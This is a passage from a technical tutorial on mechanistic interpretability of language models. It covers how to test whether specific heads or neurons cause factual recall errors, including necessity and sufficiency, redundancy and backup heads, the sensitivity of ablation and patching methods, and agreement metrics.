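| Correct run, head A patched from the failing run | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Failing run, signal patched from the correct run | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Correct run, signal patched from the failing run | 3 | 1 | +2 |

Ablating head A again removes the error, but patching it in either direction changes nothing because its output is the same in both runs. The weak signal passes both tests, since restoring it removes the error and patching it into the correct run reproduces the error in full. Δnec and Δsuf both equal the gap of 3.

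The ablation answers a different question. Joshi and colleagues define a component as necessary if, for a given input, setting it to zero would have changed the output. Head A meets that definition, because without it the model would not have said "Sydney". But this describes what the wrong answer depends on, and a wrong answer depends on many parts that are working normally. To test for a fault, the replacement has to be the component's normal state, which head A is already in. (Replacing head A's output with its average would also have done nothing here, since its average is 3. The choice of replacement value is a subject of its own.)

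Joshi and colleagues mainly criticize a different mistake, in which researchers patch a set of components, see the output change, and report that they have found "the mechanism". They argue that this result shows only that the set is sufficient to change the output. Other sets may be equally sufficient, and this one may not be necessary. Showing that it is the only sufficient set requires still more evidence.

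The example shows that sufficiency can be weak evidence. The correct run has a margin of −1, so any patch that raises m by more than 1 produces an error, and a disturbance unrelated to the natural failure could easily do that. Sufficiency is informative if the patch produces the same wrong answer as the failing run, even when the correct answer had a large lead, and if patching random components rarely does so.

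A component can also pass both tests because it relays a fault that began earlier. Suppose head B extracts too little of "Canberra" because the MLP layers at "Australia" never added it. Head B's output then differs between the runs, restoring it fixes the error, and transplanting it causes the error, even though the head works correctly. To check for this, the researcher can give head B its normal inputs in the failing run and let it compute its own output. If the output returns to normal, the fault lies upstream. The extreme case is the residual stream at the final position after the last layer, which passes both tests for every error because the model computes its answer from that vector alone.

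### Errors with more than one cause

Some errors have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and it makes a real fault look unnecessary. Suppose two paths each normally add 2 to the logit of "Canberra", while the rest of the network adds 3 to "Sydney". If both paths fail and add nothing, the model answers "Sydney". Repairing only one path doesn't correct the error, because "Canberra" then has a logit of 2 and "Sydney" still has 3.

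| Path 1 | Path 2 | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Lost | Normal | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Normal | Lost | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Lost | Lost | 3 | 0 | +3 |

Disabling either path in the correct run (top row) causes the error, so each fault is sufficient. When both paths have failed (bottom row), restoring either one leaves m at +1 and the model still outputs "Sydney", so neither fault is individually necessary. A researcher who restored components one at a time and counted how many restorations corrected the answer would conclude that neither path contributes to the error, although together they account for all of it.

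Restoring both paths at once removes the error and reveals the pair. The mean change in m would also have hinted at this, since restoring either path alone lowers the margin by 2 out of a gap of 4. Components that change m substantially without correcting any errors are therefore worth following up.

A real set of errors will have a mix of causes. For example, 100 errors might include 40 caused by the loss of path 1 alone, 40 by the loss of path 2 alone, and 20 by the loss of both. Restoring either path by itself corrects 40 errors, while restoring both corrects all 100. The 20 errors that are corrected only when both paths are restored are overdetermined.

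If the push towards "Sydney" is 1 instead of 3, each fault is necessary for the error, but neither is sufficient. With one path lost, "Canberra" still wins by 2 to 1. If both are lost, m is +1, and restoring either path corrects the error. Transplanting one fault at a time into a correct run would not produce the error, so this test would miss both faults.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these patterns as logic gates. In an AND gate the model needs every input, in an OR gate any one input is enough, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. The paper shows that noising finds all the inputs of AND gates but misses some or all of the inputs of OR gates, and that denoising does the opposite. Both find ADDER gates. Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss redundant paths.

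In the numerical example, the paths add up in the logits, as in an ADDER gate. But the model's answer depends on which logit is larger, so the paths behave like an AND gate when the push is 3 and like an OR gate when it is 1. Two faults can therefore look additive when the researcher reports margins but interdependent when the researcher reports answers.

With k suspected components, there are 2^k combinations to test for each pair of runs. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten heads is feasible, but testing every combination of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small is infeasible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that only an exhaustive search is sure to account for every interaction. It takes fewer tests to restore the strongest suspected component, leave it restored, and then search again for components whose restoration now matters. In the example, restoring path 1 brings m from +3 to +1, and a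 second search would find that restoring path 2 corrects the error.

### Backup behaviour

Redundancy also distorts ablation results. When a researcher removes an important component, others may partly compensate, making it look unimportant. Two older studies established how common this is.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared a layer's *direct effect*, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with its *total effect*, which is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also damage later layers, which should make the total effect larger. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one could contribute more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally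 lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same behaviour for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They measured it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

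If a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the ablation improved the prediction. Very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect was restored by the final normalisation step alone. This step divides the residual stream by its size, so removing a head that made the stream larger amplifies everything that remains, even if no other component takes over the head's role.

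Later work has explained more of the mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge factual statements true or false. In each model they identified one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict, and moved their activations in steps from the value on one statement to the value on its opposite. Most of the later neurons and directions they examined responded in a straight line:

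E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the contribution to the verdict, *own* is the part that does not depend on the altered neurons, and λ is the strength of their signal, from +1 (intact) to −1 (fully reversed). Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A direction with a negative slope works against the verdict in proportion to the signal, so its opposition fades when the signal weakens. On this account, much apparent repair is a reduction in opposition that was already present before the neurons were altered. The study covers one task and directions chosen because they write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may differ for open recall.

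Other components do sometimes contribute more. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these sources of repair in GPT-2 XL. With ten retrieval heads ablated, increased contributions from the remaining components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. Compensation also occurred in Pythia-410M when the weights of its retrieval heads were rounded to 4 bits, which leaves the heads active but less accurate. If a head is weak but still active in a natural failure, other components probably compensate to some extent too.

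A component may have contributed to a failure even if ablating it has little effect, because other components can compensate for its loss. Patching in a naturally faulty state is safer than ablation, since any compensation it triggers is likely to resemble what happened in the real failure. Compensation also means that an error may require more than one fault. If head B is weak but a later head normally compensates for it, the error occurs only when the later head also fails to compensate. Patching head B's faulty state alone into a correct run will therefore not reproduce the error.

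Researchers can look for backups directly. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again after removing a chosen set of primary heads, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. On IOI in GPT-2 small, removing the three primary heads lowers the correct name's margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. The ranking identified those eight backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any single-component measurement on the intact model.

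To confirm that a backup head compensates for missing primary heads, a researcher can remove the primary heads and freeze the backup at its output from the intact run. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads their method ranked highest, the margin fell by another 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a large spread. Freezing can also test a transplanted fault. If putting head B's faulty state into a correct run causes the error only when the later heads are frozen, the backups were compensating for the fault.

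The method is less convincing outside this much-studied example. Its scores correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of attention head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the parts that would have compensated for it. Measurement alone does not settle this question, and they suggest that the theory of *actual causality*, which deals with what caused a particular event, may help. In practice, the diagnosis of a failure should include both the faulty head and the backup that fell short if restoring either would have prevented the error.

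### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers who study correct behaviour use three related criteria to judge a *circuit*, a set of components that they think produces the behaviour. Each criterion has a counterpart for judging a diagnosis of a failure.

| Criterion | For a circuit behind a correct answer | For a diagnosis that blames S |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | With everything outside the circuit ablated or patched, it performs as well as the whole model | The faulty state of S alone raises m from m(C) to m(F) |
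| Completeness | The circuit and the whole model respond alike when they lose the same parts | Restoring S lowers m to m(C), and no fault outside S would have caused the error anyway |
| Minimality | Every member makes a difference, at least when certain others are missing | Leaving any member out of the joint patch weakens the result |

In the overdetermined example, attributing the error only to path 1 is partly right, since introducing that path's fault into a correct run produces the error. But the fault raises m only to +1, compared with +3 in the failing run, and restoring path 1 in the failing run leaves the error in place. If a report gives only the sufficiency result, readers cannot tell that the diagnosis is incomplete.

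Minimality matters because S can easily meet the other two criteria by including too much of the network. If S is the whole network, then m(F, S←C) = m(C) and m(C, S←F) = m(F) by construction. Chen, Yang and colleagues, like many others, measure a circuit's *sparsity*, its size relative to the network, instead of its minimality. Sparsity is a weaker safeguard because a small circuit can still contain components that contribute nothing.

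A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that a circuit can reproduce the correct answer with only one of the inputs to each OR gate, because one is enough to activate the gate. A complete circuit includes all the inputs. Two researchers can therefore find equally faithful circuits that contain different redundant paths. Combining noising with denoising made circuits in GPT-2 small more complete and more consistent between runs of the search. It did not significantly change faithfulness, so a faithfulness score alone would not have revealed what was missing.

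Gong and colleagues measure completeness as the difference between how much removing the three primary heads degrades the full model and how much it degrades the circuit. A circuit without the backup heads scored 0.47, where 0 is perfect. Adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest reduced the score to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. A competing method reached 0.18, but ablating the heads it chose affected the model quite differently from ablating the known backups, so a circuit can score well on completeness even when it includes the wrong components.

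These scores are hard to interpret because ablating more of the network doesn't always do more damage. On IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the margin of the right name by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit works, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. A component's effect in a correct run therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in a failing one.

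### How large an effect must be

There is no accepted threshold for necessity or sufficiency. Barez and colleagues propose scores that express each as a fraction of the model's performance, and recommend comparing these scores with those of random sets of components of the same size. They cite no source for the range of 60% to 80% that they call typical, so it should not serve as a pass mark.

Published effects vary widely, even for components that researchers agree are important. Ahmad and colleagues removed 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict by switching one or two neurons to their values on the opposite statement. Removing all three primary heads for IOI reduced the margin by only 11%, because backup heads compensated. The measured effect also depends heavily on the direction of the test. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored one of those three heads in a corrupted run,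 the margin of the right name rose by 2.6, but it fell by 0.3 when they corrupted the same head in a clean run.

A large effect can also leave the answer unchanged. Even after Ahmad and colleagues removed more than half of the total effect, the models still favoured the correct verdict on average. By the definitions used here, the altered neurons were clearly a major influence but were not sufficient for an error in the average case. Showing that a fault contributes to errors requires a reliable Δnec or Δsuf, while showing that it produces them requires a change in the answer.

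The fraction of the gap closed can be misleading when the gap is small. If a failing run has a margin of +0.1 and a correct run has a margin of −0.1, an ordinary disturbance can appear to close the gap several times over. It is better to exclude pairs whose gap falls below a preset limit, and to divide the mean effect by the mean gap rather than average the fractions for individual pairs.

The comparison with random components decides whether an effect of a given size is remarkable. If the researcher tests K random sets, an estimate of how often chance alone would do as well is

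p = (1 + number of random sets with an effect at least as large) / (1 + K)

With 19 random sets, p can't fall below 0.05, and with 99 it can't fall below 0.01. But most random heads do very little, so outperforming them is weak evidence. For a stricter comparison, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, damage done and amount of change to the output. Removing these groups did not expose the backups (the AUROC was 0.40). For a recall failure, the equivalent is to compare head B with other heads whose patches change the output just as much. If restoring those heads corrects the errors equally often, the researcher has not located the fault.

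### Faults spread over many components

Barez and colleagues observe that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve, because models spread a behaviour over many parts and redundant paths. Suppose that ten heads each supply 0.3 too little for "Canberra", so that m is −1 in the correct run and +2 in the failing run. Restoring one head lowers m only to +1.7, and transplanting one head's fault into the correct run raises it only to −0.7, so no single head passes either test. Restoring any seven heads corrects the error (2 − 2.1 = −0.1), and transplanting the faults of any four causes it (−1 + 1.2 = +0.2). Because all 120 possible sets of seven and all 210 possible sets of four work, the first set a researcher finds depends on the order of the search and does not establish the location of the fault.

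A diagnosis that blames one head has to pass both tests with that head, but one that names all ten should only have to pass them with the whole set. The researcher can then restore the heads in the set one by one, in random order, and plot m. If the fault is spread evenly over these heads, m should fall by about 0.3 at each step, while restoring other heads from the same layers should barely change it. If the error is overdetermined, each fault should be sufficient alone, and restoring them all together should correct the error.

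Relaxing the criteria in this way lets a researcher keep adding components until the test succeeds, because restoring enough of a network corrects any error. The researcher must therefore state the maximum set size in advance and show that random sets of that size do clearly worse. If only sets that include much of the network pass, the researcher can claim control over the error but not localisation.

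## Checking agreement across intervention methods

The results of the necessity and sufficiency tests depend on how the researcher intervenes. Most interventions put the network into a state that no prompt has produced, and the outcome is evidence about ordinary recall only if later layers process that state roughly as they would a natural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce an unnatural state. If the natural values of two neurons all lie within a circle of radius r, combining the first neuron's value from one natural state with the second's from another can give a point 1.41r from the centre, which the model has never processed. They also found departures from natural activations in three widely used techniques. Some are harmless because they don't affect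 later layers, while others activate pathways that ordinary prompts never use.

A large effect under one method doesn't distinguish these cases. Agreement between methods that would go wrong in different ways is better evidence.

### What each method changes

Suppose head B adds 3 to the logit of "Canberra" in a prompt about Australia, of which 2 is added in every question about capitals and 1 is specific to Australia. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the logit by 3. Replacing the output with its average over many countries lowers the logit by 1. Replacing it with the output from a prompt about Brazil, where the country-specific part is −0.5, lowers the logit by 1.5. All three results are correct, but readers can't interpret a reported "effect of ablating head B" without knowing what replaced the head's output.

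| Method | What the researcher does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the output to zero | Zero may be an unnatural value, and the effect includes whatever the component adds to every prompt |
| Mean ablation | Substitutes an average over chosen prompts | The average may match no real state, and constant contributions stay hidden |
| Resample ablation | Substitutes the value from another prompt | The other prompt brings its own information, which may favour a particular wrong answer |
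| Gaussian noise | Adds noise to the subject's token vectors | The noise may disrupt later components as well as hide the subject |
| Token replacement | Swaps the subject for a similar one | Anything the two subjects share stays hidden |
| Single patching | Changes one component at a time | Redundant components look unimportant |
| Joint patching | Changes several components together | A strong joint effect does not show which members matter |
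| Weight change | Alters the model's parameters | The change affects other prompts, and may work where the model does not store the fact |
| Steering | Adds a direction at a chosen strength | The effect may differ in kind at another strength |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also distinguishes a head's average output from its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The mean ablations it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the paper uses zero ablation but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads in some way.

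Interventions on activations and on weights can point to different components even when both work as intended. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares a base model with a specialised version of it. Patching activations from the specialised model into the base model shows where information takes effect during a run, for example at a component that routes or collects it, but the weights that produce the information may be elsewhere.

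Steering experiments need to test several strengths because the result at a single strength can mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer, and at the highest strength none did. At half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. The original label therefore described the feature's effect over only part of the range of strengths.

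Suppressing three features together turned 7 of 72 answers into placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. The size of the distortion alone therefore does not explain the damage. However, the random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third.

### How the corruption moves the apparent location

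The best-known demonstration of disagreement in factual recall comes from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, corrupting the input either with the Gaussian noise that Meng and colleagues had used or by replacing the subject, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of prompts, they restored the MLP activations at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

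The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, which fits the claim that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact, but the peak almost disappeared with replaced subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced subjects.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise breaks mechanisms later in the network, and found some evidence for this on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The heads that copy the right name normally gave it 58% of their attention. After noise was added, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Restoring the heads that direct them recovered the whole logit difference when a name had been replaced, but only about half when noise had been added. Restoring a clean signal evidently helps less when noise has also disrupted the components that use it. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the layer-16 peak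 is false. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

The interaction effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues described give another reason to expect such differences. A corruption that moves activations further from their clean values can change a component's measured effect, even if the component's role in normal recall is unchanged.

The choice of output measure also changed the results. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total effect at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing the subject, the ratio was 4.33 using the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 using the logit difference. Measuring probability also hides components that work against the right answer. If the corruption has already lowered the answer's probability to 0.03, no component can lower it by more than another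 0.03, whereas the logit difference can keep falling.

Finally, patching layers jointly made the location look sharper. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may work together, or the joint patch may stop corrupted information from passing through the window. If a paper reports the joint effect next to the sum, readers can at least see that the peak comes from a group of layers.

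### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found similar problems with the faithfulness scores of circuits. It describes an ablation by six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends to one later component (an *edge*). Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

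The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small originally scored 87%, the share of the full model's logit difference that it recovered. Ablating edges instead of whole components, at the positions the circuit specifies, gave a median score well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating only the specified positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave substantially higher scores than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's.

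In one of their cases, Miller and colleagues studied factual recall in Pythia-2.8B, which had to name an athlete's sport from three options. When they replaced all activations with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead used resample ablation, taking the activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those activations supplied a specific wrong answer. The proposed recall circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. This doesn't refute the circuit, because it was meant to locate where recall happens, not to include every component needed to produce the answer. But a researcher who used only resample ablation might have concluded that the circuit contained nothing about the athlete's sport.

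Miller and colleagues used tiny networks compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuit. In one network, an edge carries only token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the program, but resample ablation preserves it because the positions are the same in every prompt. The edge is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Which result is right depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

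These studies used older models, but recent work still finds that results depend on the intervention method. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that several gradient-based methods for ranking components did well when tested by patching and much less well when tested by zero ablation. Broad claims can hold across methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct uses separate neurons for different domains. Replacing the language neurons' activations with values from counterfactual prompts lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 percentage points and on other tasks by 0.4. Zero and mean ablation gave the same overall pattern in all four domains. A claim that one particular head causes an error is much narrower, so smaller differences between methods could undermine it.

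### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

A patch can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrated this for patches along a single direction. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

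output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

Only the third unit carries the signal from input to output. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second can affect the output but is zero for every input. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the third unit's value from a run on 5, the output changes to 5, as it should. If we instead patch along the direction halfway between the first and second units, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second, although neither unit contributes to the normal computation.

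Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it changes a model's answer as desired. In GPT-2 small, patching along a trained direction inside one MLP layer reduced the right name's lead on the indirect object task by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero cut the reduction to 13.5%, and patching the entire MLP slightly increased the lead. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with reductions of 141%, 128% and 124% (anything over 100% reverses the lead). In GPT-2 XL, patching along trained directions changed the answer about the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome", but removing the part that the output matrix maps to zero or patching the whole MLP also eliminated this effect.

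"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that patching a subspace of a model's activations can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. It also showed that some edits to a model's weights are roughly equivalent to such patches. Editing a layer can therefore change a fact even if that layer plays no role in recalling it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions because they regard the results as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the check rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, removing the ignored part of the third unit's direction reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, but only because the remaining vector is shorter than before. Patching along a direction requires a vector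 of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection. The rescaled output is also 5 for the misleading direction, so this small network cannot show whether the check is sound.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only force one particular answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that the 46.7% reduction on the name task changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that a few components with effects of that size could together change the answer. Given both papers, a sensible recall diagnosis would test a trained direction on facts outside its training set and compare its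 effect with that of patching the whole component.

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew which successful patches used the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. In 1.4 million interventions on grammar and pronoun tasks, trained directions often used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, the pathways dominated 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, except where each affected neuron stayed within its natural range.

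Checking how far the patched activation lies from natural ones did not work as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation separated wrong-route successes from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen did better by limiting later neurons to the values they take in natural runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed single neurons out of their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

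In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the grammar task did, but only for directions that Liu and Chen had trained while excluding the directions that normally carry the information. Ordinary patching therefore seems fairly safe from this fault, though their check could have missed pathways that stay within the usual ranges. Directions found by optimisation deserve more suspicion.

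### Measuring agreement

Each method gives every component a score, and no single number captures how well two sets of scores agree. *Rank correlation* compares the order of all components, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In a large network most components do little, so their order is largely noise and can hide agreement about the few that matter. The *Jaccard index* compares only the components that each method selects:

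J(X, Y) = components in both sets / components in either set

Suppose a model has 100 heads and each of two methods selects the five with the largest effects:

- Patching from a correct run selects heads 3, 17, 42, 58 and 90.
- Mean ablation selects heads 17, 42, 58, 61 and 77.

The sets share three heads and contain seven between them, so J = 3/7, or 0.43. Two random sets of five would score about 0.03, so this is strong agreement. If each method had selected 50 heads, random sets would have scored about 0.33, and 0.43 would be weak evidence of agreement. For sets of k components out of n, the score expected by chance is roughly k/(2n − k). *Explanation Multiplicity* reports an average instability of 0.27 across circuits from different defensible analyses, but random circuits of the same size scored 0.42, so the circuits were less stable than 0.27 alone suggests.

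The Jaccard index also ignores the direction of effect. Two methods might both select head 42 even though it favours the right answer according to one and the wrong answer according to the other. The researcher should therefore write down which sign each method should give, then report the share of selected components on which the signs agree. If head B contributes too little to "Canberra", restoring it should lower the error margin and ablating it should raise the margin, so opposite signs would mean that the methods agree. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) used signs to check predictions about ablating single features, and found that predictions from gradients had the right sign far more often than predictions from probes.

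Agreement can be low even between closely related methods. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two fast approximations to patching on six tasks and five models, using the same prompt pairs for both. The two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.36, and the circuits they found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23 (0.16 for neurons). Circuits that one of the methods found for *different* tasks overlapped far more, at 0.56. Much of what that method found therefore reflected the method itself, or MLP blocks that matter for almost every task. A recall diagnosis needs a similar control. Each method should also be run on an unrelated set of errors, and the overlap for the diagnosed errors should be clearly higher.

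Circuits with low overlap can still behave the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.37 that produced equivalent outputs, and almost no correlation between overlap and whether a circuit worked under other conditions. Set overlap measures whether two methods identify the same parts. To test whether those parts do the same job, researchers have to swap the sets and repeat the interventions.

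### Choosing methods that can fail separately

In the first toy model, head B adds 5 to the logit of "Canberra" in a correct run but only 1 in a failing run. The researcher can test whether this weak output causes the error in three ways. Patching the head's normal output into the failing run should change the error margin from +1 to −3, provided that the correct run is a fair comparison. Multiplying the head's own weak output by 5 should have the same result without using another run, provided that the output is only too weak and not wrong in content. Blocking the head's attention to "Australia" in the correct run should reproduce the error, provided that the head doesn't pick up the answer from another word.

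A full comparison then takes five steps:

1. For each method, write down the state it creates and the assumption most likely to fail. Choose at least two methods whose assumptions differ.
2. Fix the prompts, layers, token positions, replacement values, steering strengths, output measure and number of selected components before looking at results.
3. Run every method on the same pairs of failing and correct runs, with random components as controls.
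4. Repeat each method on redrawn prompts, because two methods can hardly agree better than each agrees with itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures this self-agreement with the Jaccard index.
5. Report the rank correlation, the Jaccard index with its chance level, and the agreement in direction, including for any method that contradicts the diagnosis.

Researchers most often neglect the first step, which is to check that the intervention methods make different changes to the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) repeated a set of zero ablations as mean ablations. In five of seven models, the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, but the average activations in those models were very close to zero, so the two methods were making almost the same change. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ clearly from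 zero, the correlation was 0.541. The GPT-2 result is more informative because the methods could have disagreed only in that model.

*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined more varied methods to study whether a model's confidence comes from the same parts as its factual answers. The study used eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five datasets. For each model, the researchers trained a probe on the last layer to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly, then compared how interventions changed the answers and the probe's output. They used causal tracing, zeroed single attention or MLP layers, and zeroed random groups of layers. For the random groups, they estimated each layer's effect by linear regression, which helps when other layers compensate for the loss of one. Under all three methods, accuracy and confidence largely responded to the same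 interventions.

Together, the three methods give better evidence than any one of them would have given alone. Causal tracing adds information about token positions, and the random groups make it less likely that redundancy hid an important layer. However, the tracing also set the subject's token vectors to zero instead of adding noise, so all three methods rely on zeroed values, and an abnormal reaction to zeros could affect every result. The probe also reads the last layer, so damage that spoils the answer may disturb the probe's input too. Repeating the interventions with resampled activations would test whether the results depend on zeroing.

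In the tracing experiment, Teplica and colleagues left out questions that the model got confidently wrong, because they could not identify components that contributed to a correct answer. This also limits the experiment's use for diagnosing failures, since those are often the errors that a diagnosis has to explain.

### What disagreement can mean

When methods disagree, one of them may have produced an artefact. This is the most likely explanation if the effect appears only under the most disruptive intervention. The researcher can test for this by moving the activation from its failing value to its normal value in small steps and seeing whether the answer changes only when the activation leaves its usual range. For a trained direction, patching the whole component is a quick check.

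The methods may also measure different things, as in the example where zeroing head B removes 3 but replacing its output with the average removes only 1. Measuring the head's average contribution will confirm or exclude this. If the fault is the loss of a normally constant contribution, zero ablation may reveal the component's importance while mean ablation misses it. The diagnosis should then describe the head as supporting questions about capitals in general, not as retrieving "Canberra".

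A third possibility is that the fault is spread over many components and each method finds a different part. To test this, the researcher should restore the set that each method selected, and then both sets together. If each set alone corrects the same errors, either can supply the missing information. If only the combined set corrects them, and random sets of the same size do not, the fault probably spans both sets or involves components that act only in combination. Neither result shows that a single head causes the errors, even if one method ranked it first.

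## Predicting errors that were not used to form the diagnosis

Several intervention methods can identify the same components even when those components explain only the errors the researcher started with. A model has hundreds of attention heads, and some of them will behave unusually by chance on a few dozen failing prompts. Methods run on those same prompts can all pick out these heads. Testing the diagnosis on new errors guards against this, but researchers can predict errors in several ways, most of which reveal little about the cause.

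### Detection, transfer and prediction

A *detector* is a score that separates wrong answers from right ones on questions like those it was trained on. Most probes for factual errors are detectors. A *transferable score* keeps working when the questions come from another dataset, language or prompt format. Researchers have run transfer tests on classifiers built on so-called hallucination neurons and on a policy for when a model should decline to answer.

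A *mechanistic prediction* follows from the explanation of the fault. It specifies, before anyone has seen the model's answers, which questions the model will get wrong, what the model will answer instead, and which intervention will correct the errors.

In the invented diagnosis of capitals, head B contributes too little to the capital, so the model names a larger city instead. A detector that tracks fame would predict more errors on Mongolia than on Australia, because Australia is far better known. The diagnosis predicts more errors on Australia, where the model should answer "Sydney" and restoring head B should bring back "Canberra". A weak head B should do little harm on Mongolia, because Ulaanbaatar is both its capital and its largest city. If the errors occur on Mongolia instead, the diagnosis is wrong, however well head B's output separated right from wrong answers in the original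 data.

A detector involves no such commitment. It works if its input correlates with errors for any reason, for example because both depend on how rarely the subject occurs in text. Suppose a detector of Gemini 3 Pro's recall failures used only whether an encoded fact came from the most or the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages. Based on the results of Calderon and colleagues, it would have an AUROC of about 0.64 with equal numbers of facts from each group. A detector that transfers to a new dataset could still be relying on rarity, because rare subjects are likely to be harder there too.

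### Attention to the subject

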